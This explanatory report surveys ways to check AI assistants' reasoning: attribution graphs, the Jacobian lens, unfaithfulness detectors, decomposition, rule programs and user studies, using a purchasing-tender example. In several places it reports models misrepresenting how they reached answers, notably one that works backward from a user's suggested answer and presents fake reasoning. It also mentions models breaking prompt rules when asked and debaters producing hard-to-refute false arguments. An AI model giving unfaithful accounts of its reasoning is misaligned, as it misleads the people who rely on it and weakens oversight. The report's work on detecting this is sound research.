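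The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its response described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The arithmetic is right and follows the method taught in schools, but the graph showed none of these steps. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that need not resemble them. An employee who asks an assistant how it reached a figure may get a similar textbook explanation.

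The table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum. One example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995, and the model seems to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

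Sometimes the graph and the written explanation agree. Given the symptoms of a pregnant patient, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances and then gave suspected preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared anywhere in the text. Suppressing those features changed the model's most likely suggestion to asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead.

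The method can also catch false reasoning. In one test, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and then multiply the result by 5. A user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one.

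### How much labour a graph takes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases above are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model did. An experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a readable graph, and follow-up tests take more time. Anthropic estimates the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

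The tender question is much longer. Its five passages of 512 tokens total 2,560 tokens before the question itself, and a graph explains the choice of only one output token. If a company received 10,000 questions a day and spent two hours on each, it would need 2,500 people working eight-hour days, and most of them would find nothing useful. Fully tracing long written reasoning also takes a lot of computation, according to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026).

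A more awkward problem for systems that answer from documents is that the graph can't explain why the model fetched one piece of information and not another. It can include information that moved from a passage to the answer, but only because it copies the model's attention patterns. In the cosine example, the graph didn't show why the model used the user's suggestion at all. If an assistant had both purchasing policies in its prompt and used the old limit, its maintainers would want to know why it chose that limit over the other.

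*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuits where removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the readable part depended on a remainder that nobody had interpreted. A graph that shows no sign of a problem is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Lindsey and colleagues say much the same about using their method for safety audits.

### Reading the middle layers as words

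A newer method, the "Jacobian lens", identifies which words an internal state makes the model likely to write, without producing a detailed map. Gurnee and colleagues published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*.

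A model normally converts only its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The lens estimates what a state in an earlier layer would contribute to that last layer:

$$\mathbf{J}_{\ell} = \underset{t}{\text{average}}\left(\sum_{k \geq 0} \frac{\partial \mathbf{z}_{t+k}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{t}}\right) \qquad \text{word probabilities} = \text{softmax}\left(\mathbf{W}\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{J}_{\ell}\,\mathbf{h}_t)\right)$$

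Here **h** is the state at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and **z** is the last layer's state *k* tokens later. The matrix **J** describes how a small change in **h** affects the last layer's state at the same token and all later ones, averaged over many ordinary texts. The second formula applies **J** to a particular state, then applies **W**, the model's usual conversion to words, which gives a ranked list of words for each layer.

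In the tender case, "outdated" might rank high in a middle layer even though the assistant never wrote it. That would be a good reason to check the policy's date, but it would not show that the model had used the idea to reach its answer, since information can be present in a model without affecting the output. To find out, a researcher would have to change the state and see whether the answer changed. Because **J** is an average over unrelated texts, it describes what such a state usually leads to, which may differ from what the state did in this run.

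The lens is much quicker to use than an attribution graph because the average has to be computed only once per model. Wang and colleagues computed it from 1,000 short Wikipedia extracts.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically

Researchers want a program that reads a model's activations and flags reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. *SIFT* (2026) explains that an internal detector is appealing because it might reveal that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

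In October 2026 Wang and colleagues presented a more elaborate detector, VERITAS. It divides reasoning into five phases and compares the activations in each phase and layer with words from the Jacobian lens. The words come from pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question. On one dataset, words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were more strongly present in faithful reasoning. A classifier then combines measures of how strong these signals are, where they occur and how they change.

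The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: the faithful examples a method labels correctly and the unfaithful examples it labels correctly. Guessing gives 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because 87.5% of the BonaFide examples are unfaithful, so a program that always answered "unfaithful" would score 87.5%. Each cell gives the result with a Qwen model (Qwen3-4B for VERITAS and the probe, Qwen2.5-7B for the judge), then with Llama 3.1 8B.

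| Dataset | VERITAS | Probe on the last token | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (misleading hints) | 85.2% / 88.4% | 81.9% / 74.0% | 58.1% / 42.5% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 76.5% / 72.0% | 73.0% / 67.7% | 67.3% / 53.6% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 71.9% / 68.8% | 56.1% / 62.2% | 60.6% / 59.1% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.8% / 77.3% | 55.9% / 62.5% | 57.1% / 47.8% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 64.1% / 62.1% | 51.7% / 55.8% | 44.4% / 47.9% |

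VERITAS averages about 74%. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one of the last four datasets and applied it unchanged to another, it kept 88% to 90% of its performance.

However, VERITAS feeds finished text to Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B and reads that model's activations, not those of the model that wrote the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the text in the last four datasets, so Qwen3-4B wrote none of it. When Qwen3-4B reads these datasets, anything VERITAS detects must be recoverable from the text, because another model computed the original answer. VERITAS is a promising way to analyse written reasoning, but it hardly traces how the original model reached its answer.

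The judges in the table were also small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the same four datasets from the text alone. It scored unfaithful reasoning higher than faithful reasoning in 78% of possible pairs. The corresponding figures for VERITAS with Qwen3-4B range from 67% to 84%. The two studies calculated their figures differently, but a better judge might close much of the gap.

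Angdembay and colleagues probed the models that had written the reasoning by running the stored text through them again. Their probes worked on Llama's wrong answers and Qwen2.5's right ones. In both models, a probe trained on wrong answers failed on right ones, and vice versa. Probes also easily learned to recognise reasoning that a model had written when told to justify a given answer, but this didn't help them find the cases that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. A vendor's high score on artificial examples may therefore be weak evidence that its tool can detect unfaithful reasoning in practice.

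The labels themselves are open to doubt. The annotators could not see the model's computation, and Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could plausibly see whether each answer was correct. The reasoning they marked as unfaithful led to a wrong answer 69% of the time.

Still, activations seem to contain information that the text leaves out. On one group of wrong answers, Angdembay and colleagues found that the judge's and the probe's scores were almost unrelated, and that combining them worked slightly better than using the judge alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that makes forecasts from news articles. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. The output of a probe on the model's activations moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these cases.

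### Tracing an answer to training data

If an assistant answers from memory, the source is somewhere in its training data, not in the prompt or the company's files. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes two ways to look for the source.

OLMoTrace finds the longest runs of words in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data, so a reader can open the documents that contain them. This can expose a memorised passage, which is useful if someone suspects that the model has reproduced copyrighted text.

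But finding an answer's wording in a document does not show that the document caused the answer. Suppose the assistant writes that "applications must be kept for six months", and a search of the training data finds those words on an old recruitment website. The model may have learned the rule from hundreds of pages that word it differently, or copied the sentence from a policy in its prompt. The website might quote the rule only to say that it no longer applies. A document can also shape an answer without sharing a phrase with it.

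Influence functions try to estimate the cause. They ask how the answer would change if a training document *z* had counted slightly more during training:

$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

*f* is the log-probability of the answer, *θ* is the model's parameters, and *ℒ* measures how badly the model predicts the document. The two gradients describe how *f* and *ℒ* respond to small changes in *θ*, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive score means that giving the document more weight would have made the answer more probable. In a translation example, Barez and colleagues show that the method can find influential documents with no exact match.

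Researchers can only approximate *H* for a model with billions of parameters, and the calculation takes a great deal of memory and computing power. Barez and colleagues add that errors build up during training, and that two training runs can differ by chance, for instance because the documents were in a different order. A low score can also mislead, as with repeated passages in a prompt, because no single page matters much if a thousand state the same rule.

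Both methods need the training data. Many developers who publish a model's parameters don't release that data, so a company can often inspect an open-weight model's activations but not search its training data.

### Models built to be easier to read

These methods all try to decode a model that nobody designed to be readable. Barez and colleagues also survey attempts to build readability in from the start. One approach forces most of a model's connections to zero during training, so each part depends on only a few others and a researcher can follow a computation without pruning millions of links. Others restrict attention in a similar way or train the model to use few features at once.

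Ordinary training searches for the parameters that predict text best, and requiring most connections to be zero excludes many of the candidates. A readable model may therefore perform worse than an ordinary one of the same size, or need more computation to match it. A buyer should ask for a comparison with an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, since a comparison with an older or smaller model could hide any loss in performance.

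Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether such designs can ever lead to a complete understanding of a model. Even complete understanding would be of limited help with many workplace questions, because a perfectly readable model that received only the 2024 policy would still get the tender wrong.

### What an organisation can use now

Companies that rent a closed model normally can't see its activations. Anthropic could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model, but its customers can't do the same. They can still change a passage and ask again to see whether the answer changes.

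An organisation that runs an open-weight model can do more, because in May 2025 Anthropic released a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. The graphs can be explored on a website called Neuronpedia. The library suits an engineer who wants to know why an assistant keeps making a particular mistake and can reproduce it with a short prompt. The analysis will probably take hours and may well not explain the mistake.

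She doesn't need to have saved the activations when the mistake occurred. For Llama 3.1 8B, the activations after every layer total about 260 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. That comes to roughly 670 megabytes for the five passages in the tender prompt, compared with about 10 kilobytes for their text. It makes more sense to keep the exact text and the model's parameters, then recompute the activations for the few answers that someone investigates.

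Checking every answer requires a program that runs without a researcher, and for now that means something like a probe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers come with unfaithful reasoning, and a detector correctly classifies 74% of both the faithful and the unfaithful cases. It flags 74 of the unfaithful cases and misses 26, but it also flags 234 faithful ones, so about three in four flags are false alarms. Even a correct flag doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. Such a detector could help choose which answers a person reviews first, provided the company has tested it on its own model and documents and repeats the test whenever it changes the model.

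## Can a system be built so that its reasoning can be checked without trusting the model's account?

Most companies can't look inside the model they use, and its written reasoning may not describe how it reached an answer. But they can design the surrounding software so that less depends on the model. If an ordinary program compares the €40,000 with the spending limit, anyone can check the comparison by running it again, without relying on the model's account.

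A person can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or the argument for it, without knowing how the model produced it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) call this "verifiability without transparency" in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Designers make this possible by moving the important steps out of the model's text and into something a person or program can inspect, such as a list of sub-answers, a database query, a coded rule or a graph of facts, though each of these can have different kinds of errors.

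### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Ought, which developed the research assistant Elicit, made an early argument for this approach. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts supervising outcomes, which means adjusting a system according to how good its results are, with supervising process, which means checking that each step is the right thing to do. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because similar telescopes had succeeded. Process supervision suits decisions whose results arrive late or never, such as when a company may not learn for years that it should have held a tender.

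For the tender, the system could answer separate questions about which purchasing policy is in force, what limit it sets, whether older contracts are exempt, and whether €40,000 exceeds the limit. A reviewer who sees "the 2024 policy" as the answer to the first question is more likely to notice the error than one who sees only "yes".

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, tried this at Ought on questions about medical trials, such as whether a trial used a placebo. Their original program picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and had a model answer from it. It was wrong on 14 of 48 papers, and the intermediate results showed that in every case it had failed to pick the paragraph that most clearly stated a placebo was used. A new version had the model answer from each paragraph separately and combined the answers, which raised accuracy from 71% to 98%.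 Accuracy at describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, but this was measured on only 20 papers.

The intermediate results helped the developers find the fault, but the developers already knew the right answers, and an employee wouldn't. The new version also included a step that imitated how the researchers reasoned about a trial, but it contributed almost nothing to the gain. A simple search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same task, so steps that look sensible may not all be useful.

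Splitting a question into parts can also make the answer depend more on the visible reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model write sub-questions, answer each in a separate context, and then answer the original question from the results. They compared this method with ordinary chain of thought on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. If a user's prompt suggests a wrong answer, a sub-question asked separately usually won't contain the suggestion.

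| | Chain of thought | Separate sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when researchers planted mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the prompt contained a misleading bias | 11.3 points | 3.6 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate calls removed some hidden influences, but it also removed context that the model needed. The model was an early version of Claude, so this trade-off matters more than the exact figures. Two thirds of the answers still didn't change when the reasoning contained a planted mistake, because the last call doesn't have to use the sub-answers.

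Correct sub-answers don't guarantee a correct conclusion either. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Press and colleagues in which models answered every sub-question correctly but still got the final answer wrong about 40% of the time. Adding steps also makes an error more likely. If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 are right only 67% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) deals with this by making the steps as small as possible, correcting errors at each one, and discarding outputs whose form suggests a mistake. This works best for tasks that divide cleanly into small steps, and a contract dispute may not.

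People who review the steps face similar problems. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Showing one person all the steps does not fully solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in long lists of an agent's steps. A dishonest argument may be even harder to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which one AI debater can easily produce a false argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute. A known debate format avoids this, but only for problems that split into sub-problems in a sufficiently stable way.

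A recent experiment suggests that splitting a question into parts for people to answer helps on some tasks but not others. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, had it split them up, and asked people to answer the parts it was least sure of. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but did not rise on detecting deception. The researchers think the sub-questions covered what a conversation was about and missed whether the AI was being deceptive. Each figure comes from a small number of questions, but the explanation is plausible, since deception may show only in how the parts fit together.

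A designer can fix the sub-questions in advance or let the model choose them. According to *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a fixed list gives more consistent results and lets designers add checks for known weaknesses, but it can't adapt to an unusual case. A fixed list seems better for approvals that follow the same procedure every time. It also lets the auditor compare the same steps across hundreds of decisions.

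### Steps that a program can run again

Some sub-questions need no language model to answer them. If the purchasing team wants to know how much the company has already added to contract 7731, the model can write a database query and leave the calculation to the database:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM extensions
WHERE contract_id = 7731 AND status = 'approved';
```

When a system calculates an answer with a database query or code in a language such as Python, the organisation can store the query or code, its input and its result. An auditor who reruns the query on a saved copy of the database will get the same total, whereas a language model might give a different answer the second time. The auditor can also read the query to see exactly what the system counted.

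However, a query can run without errors and still be wrong. This one leaves out extensions that a manager has signed but nobody has marked as approved, and its total would be misleading if some amounts included tax and others didn't. Running it again would repeat the mistake, so someone has to read the query and know what the database fields mean and what the employee wanted to find out.

A program can also check everything, which people rarely have time to do. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. If an organiser checks one of *J* requirements at random, she has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a conflict if there is one. After *k* independent checks, the chance of missing it is at most:

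$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{J}\right)^k$$

With one conflict among 40 requirements, she would still miss it 60% of the time after 20 random checks, and 8% of the time after 100. She may also make mistakes. If she gets each check right 98% of the time, a faultless schedule has only about a 67% chance of passing 20 checks. A program that checks all 40 requirements avoids both problems, as long as the list is complete.

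### Rules with validity dates

For a rule such as the purchasing limit, the organisation can go further and write the rule itself in a form that a program can apply. Suppose the 2026 policy took effect on 1 January. The purchasing team would enter both policies like this:

| Rule | Limit without a tender | Valid from | Valid until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract extensions | €50,000 | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2025 | 2024 policy, clause 4.2 |
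| Contract extensions | €30,000 | 1 January 2026 | open | 2026 policy, clause 4.2 |

When the employee asks her question on 14 September 2026, the model only has to extract the type of request and the amount. The program takes the date from the clock and looks for rules on contract extensions that are valid that day. If it finds none or more than one, it stops and refers the question to a person. Here it finds one, and compares the amount *a* with the limit *L* on date *t*:

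$$\text{tender required} \iff a > L(t)$$

Since 40,000 is greater than 30,000, she needs a tender. The program can print the rule, the clause and the comparison next to the answer, and this explanation is faithful because it consists of the steps the program ran. The original mistake can't recur in the same form, since the choice of policy no longer depends on which passage most resembles the question.

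Other errors survive, and some get worse:

| Error | What happens now |
|---|---|
| The search ranks the old policy first | No effect, because the program selects the rule by date |
| The model compares the amounts wrongly | No effect, because the program compares them |
| Someone enters €300,000 instead of €30,000 | Every employee gets the same wrong answer |
| Nobody enters the 2026 policy, and the 2024 rule has no end date | The program applies the €50,000 limit and answers "no tender" |
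| The model reads €40,000 as €4,000 | The program correctly applies the rule to the wrong amount |
| The model treats the extension as a new purchase | The program applies a different rule |
| The model writes "no tender" although the program returned the opposite | The employee reads the wrong answer, unless the software inserts the result itself |

The organisation can catch many of these errors with little effort. A second person can compare each entry with the clause, and a few tests can cover amounts just below and above the limit and dates on either side of a change. To catch missing policies, the organisation could have each rule expire after a year unless its owner confirms it. Before applying the rule, the software could also show the employee "extension of contract 7731 by €40,000" and ask her to correct any mistakes.

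It is harder to notice when a rule differs slightly from the policy it is meant to represent. Zhang and colleagues mention the same difficulty in mathematics. A proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs exactly, can confirm a theorem that doesn't match the original claim in words. In the tender case, the rule checks each extension separately, so it would approve two extensions of €20,000. If the finance director lowered the limit to stop suppliers from expanding small contracts step by step, the program would allow what she wanted to prevent. The rule should then compare the limit with the sum of all extensions, which the database query above could supply, but only someone who knows the purpose of the policy would think to ask for this.

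### A harness around the model

In July 2026 Ahn and Kim described applying similar ideas to their whole investment-briefing assistant for Korean companies. The code around the model, which they call a harness, determines which sources and statements an answer may use, and the model only turns them into readable text.

A document can enter the system only if it is on a register that lists its issuer, the company it concerns and how the assistant may use it. Software extracts candidate statements from the document. A candidate becomes a usable claim only when it has a source link, a company, a type, a verification status and a rule for its use. One claim is that Samsung Electronics had revenue of 300.9 trillion won and operating income of 32.7 trillion won in 2024, with a link to the official filing. The assistant had 113 usable claims.

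When a question arrives, code identifies the company, selects a few claims about it and plans the sections of the answer. The model receives the claims and the plan, and writes the text. Code then checks the format and links, and looks for internal identifiers and investment advice such as "buy" or a target price. If the output is invalid, a template program writes the answer from the same claims without a language model.

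Ahn and Kim asked three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same 30 questions three times each. All 270 runs passed the checks that the code enforces, such as those for links and investment advice, but 72 failed at least one check on the part the model wrote. Based on the published counts, the template had already replaced the model's answer in at least 34 of these 72 runs. The rest, at most 38, lacked an expected claim or another required element, which the evaluation recorded but did not repair. The harness therefore controlled some properties of every answer but could not make the models write complete answers.

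Another test shows the importance of enforcing rules in code. Ahn and Kim gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same rules in three set-ups and ran each one 120 times. In 30 runs, the question was a request for investment advice or internal data.

| Set-up | Forbidden content reached the reader | Harmless questions refused | Runs answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| Rules in the prompt, separate filter on the output | 0 | 4 | 88 |
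| Harness with template as fallback | 0 | 0 | 120 |

When the rules were only in the prompt, the model broke them every time someone asked it to. A newer model might follow them better, but a check in code doesn't depend on the model following them. The figures in the last column, which Ahn and Kim call utility, are a poor measure of quality because they match the number of runs that the software did not block, including runs whose answers contained forbidden content.

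Ahn and Kim also did not evaluate whether the claims were correct, which is what an investor would most want to know. None of the checks they list compares the meaning of the model's sentences with the claims. If the model wrote that Samsung's margin had fallen when the filing showed that it had risen, the answer could still pass if it included the right claim and link. Ahn and Kim also wrote both the system and the questions. Their checks caught all seven faults they deliberately introduced into a valid answer, but the checks were designed to find those faults. Their code and results are public, so another team could try faults that are harder to catch.

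### Answering from a graph of sourced facts

A knowledge graph shows how facts relate to one another, which a list of claims doesn't. It stores them as nodes with labelled connections, for example from a company to a report, from the report to a page, and from the page to a figure. An ontology defines the kinds of things and connections the graph may contain. If it distinguishes forecasts from actual results, a program can block the use of one in place of the other.

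*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, August 2026) presents a system of this kind for corporate finance. To answer a question about Amazon's net income in the 2019 financial year, the system finds the nodes for Amazon, net income and 2019, then follows the connections from there. It is not allowed to select evidence about any other company. It ranks the evidence it can reach by a weighted score, with the most weight on similarity of wording, and gives the best passages to a language model. It also stores the path to each passage and the reasons for rejecting others along the way. For the Amazon question, keyword search ranked a page from Nike's annual report first, while the graph system chose the correct page from Amazon's report.

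Lunyakin tested it on 145 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports. Traceability was measured by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of cited passages that are on the benchmark's list of correct sources, and recall *R*, the share of those sources that the answer cites:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| System | Correct answers | Citation traceability F1 | Evidence about the wrong company |
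|---|---|---|---|
| Model without documents | 4.1% | 0 | – |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 11.7% | 0.463 | 16.8% |
| Keyword search weighted for financial terms | 11.7% | 0.418 | 20.2% |
| Graph without ontology | 10.3% | 0.488 | 0% |
| Graph with ontology | 11.0% | 0.515 | 0% |

The ontology did not make the answers more accurate. The scoring accepted only exact or numerically equivalent answers, so the true accuracy is probably higher than reported. A second language model reviewed 30 answers per system and accepted 9 (30%) from the graph with the ontology and 7 (23%) from BM25. The model that wrote the answers had only 8 billion parameters, and its reasoning mode was switched off.

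Traceability improved by 0.052 over BM25 and by 0.027 over the graph without an ontology. The 95% confidence intervals (0.024 to 0.083 and 0.006 to 0.050) exclude zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the gains are small. Over 145 questions, a gain of 0.027 is equivalent to about four answers going from no correct citations to perfect ones. The two graph systems scored the same on 131 questions. The traceability scores themselves are also modest. The systems selected about three passages per question, and an answer that cites three passages when only one is correct gets an F1 of 0.5. A reviewer would still have to check every citation.

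It is also unclear how much of the gain over BM25 requires a graph. Both graph systems could use only evidence about the right company, but an ordinary search can also filter by company. Lunyakin acknowledges this and plans to test it. The systems also searched a pool of just 189 passages, assembled from the benchmark's correct evidence, which is far easier than searching full reports or a company's shared drive.

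As with the harness, the evidence comes from the person who built the system. Lunyakin worked alone, but he prominently reported the lack of any accuracy gain and published the scripts. He also reports that some connections in an earlier version stored the wrong passage ID, so some paths led to the wrong evidence even though every path looked complete. A check for mismatches found the error, but only counting complete paths would have missed it.

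The most important result for the tender is that when a question named a financial year, 20.5% of the evidence that the ontology system selected came from a different year. For the Amazon question, two of the three passages were about 2017. The system treated the company as a fixed boundary but used the year only to raise or lower a passage's score, so a close match in wording could outweigh a wrong year. A purchasing assistant with the same design could easily retrieve the 2024 policy again. To prevent this, its designers would have to make the validity date a fixed boundary too, as in the table of rules.

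### What it costs

Someone has to build all this and keep it up to date. If entering, checking and testing one rule takes four hours, it costs €240 at the earlier rate of €1 a minute, and avoiding a single €300 mistake would repay that. The purchasing limit is clearly worth encoding because many employees ask about it and it changes only every few years. Encoding a clause that comes up once a decade would make little sense. An ontology costs more, because finance staff and engineers first have to agree on what terms like "operating cost" mean. Lunyakin does not estimate this cost, and his evaluation left out the stages where experts would define the questions and check the graph.

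Coverage is limited as well. Ahn and Kim's 113 claims were enough for 30 prepared questions, but employees ask about a much wider range of topics. A company will probably encode a few rules that have serious consequences when broken and use ordinary retrieval for everything else. The assistant should then mark which kind of answer it is giving, or employees may assume that a program has checked the retrieved answers too.

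Developers may also be tempted to let the model handle the steps again. Ought predicted that training a whole system on its final results would almost always improve whatever score developers were tracking, but that the parts would lose their separate meaning. Developers who reward search agents only for correct answers do something similar. A company may face the same choice when a new model answers purchasing questions slightly more accurately on average than its rule program. If it switched to the model, it could no longer show which limit produced an answer.

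Some questions can't be reduced to a rule. Suppose the policy exempts emergency repairs, and a supplier wants to replace a boiler that still works but may not last the winter. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues similarly that when people split up a hard task in AI research, some of the parts are still questions of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. The program could handle the amounts and dates, refer the question of whether the boiler is an emergency to the head of facilities, and store her decision with her name and reasons.

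The purchasing team could instead define an emergency as a repair needed within 48 hours. Employees would get consistent answers, and a program could check them. But the new definition would exclude the boiler, which the original policy might have allowed. This changes the policy, so whoever is responsible for the policy should make the decision, not the engineer writing the rule.

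## Do people judge answers better when they can see sources and reasoning?

A rule program can check whether €40,000 exceeds a limit, but a person still has to decide whether to accept most of what an assistant writes. Designers add sources and reasoning to help people decide. Experiments since 2025 suggest that some of these displays help people catch wrong answers, while others mainly make people more willing to accept any answer.

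### Trust, reliance and good decisions

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I could trust the AI tool". Reliance is an action, such as accepting an answer or copying it into a memo. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

A display can raise trust and reliance while making decisions worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees judge 100 answers, of which 80 are right:

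| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–7) | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 74 |

The explanations raise the number of accepted answers from 72 to 86 but reduce the number of correct decisions by two. The harm is greater than that small drop suggests, because accepting a wrong answer costs more than rejecting a right one. If each accepted error costs €300 and each needless rejection costs €20 for a 20-minute search, the total cost of mistakes rises from €2,720 to €5,000. A vendor's report that users trusted the assistant more is therefore not enough to show that it helped them.

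*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle false AI answers. It separates two steps that can come before reliance: scepticism, which is noticing that an answer may need checking, and verification, which is checking it. Nearly all the reviewed studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so it is often unclear why a display worked or failed.

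### Explanations and links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

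| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = .002). Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their protection against wrong answers. Explanations also seem to have left people with fewer doubts. For right answers without links, an explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%.

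Even with links, people got only about half of the questions right. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one. The effects might be smaller or larger on questions that employees are more likely to guess correctly.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and some wrote that just seeing sources made an answer more credible. A link can therefore give readers who don't click it another reason to accept a mistake. The linked pages were generally accurate, so opening one could expose a wrong answer. The experiment gives no reason to expect that links protect people from outdated documents such as the 2024 policy.

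People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and these were accidental, so those three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

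### Passages, whole documents and AI explanations

A link to a source usually opens the whole document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested whether showing the relevant passages works better. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and a third read an explanation by a language model.

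| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two rows above it, given that 30% of the answers were wrong:

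$$\text{share caught} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{correct judgements} - \text{answers accepted}}{0.3}\right)$$

Overall accuracy was similar across the three displays, with no statistically significant differences. The people who read AI explanations did about as well overall because they accepted almost every right answer, and most answers were right. But they missed more than half of the errors. Their average score on wrong answers was 1.18 standard deviations below that of the group with the whole article (*d* = 1.18), a very large difference for this kind of study.

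Part of that gap may come from how Irons and colleagues set up the explanations. They prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations based on a real check might do less harm. Many of the planted errors were also easy to spot once a reader had the right paragraph, such as "Alberta, Canada" given as the location of a study in Scotland. Readers would need to take more care with a passage that allows extensions "except for framework contracts".

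However, by the same estimate, people who saw passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those who had the whole article. The whole-article group also did somewhat better on answers that summarised or listed several things, although this difference could be chance (p = .08). Readers can check a single fact against a passage, but may need the surrounding text to check a summary.

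### Matching claims to evidence

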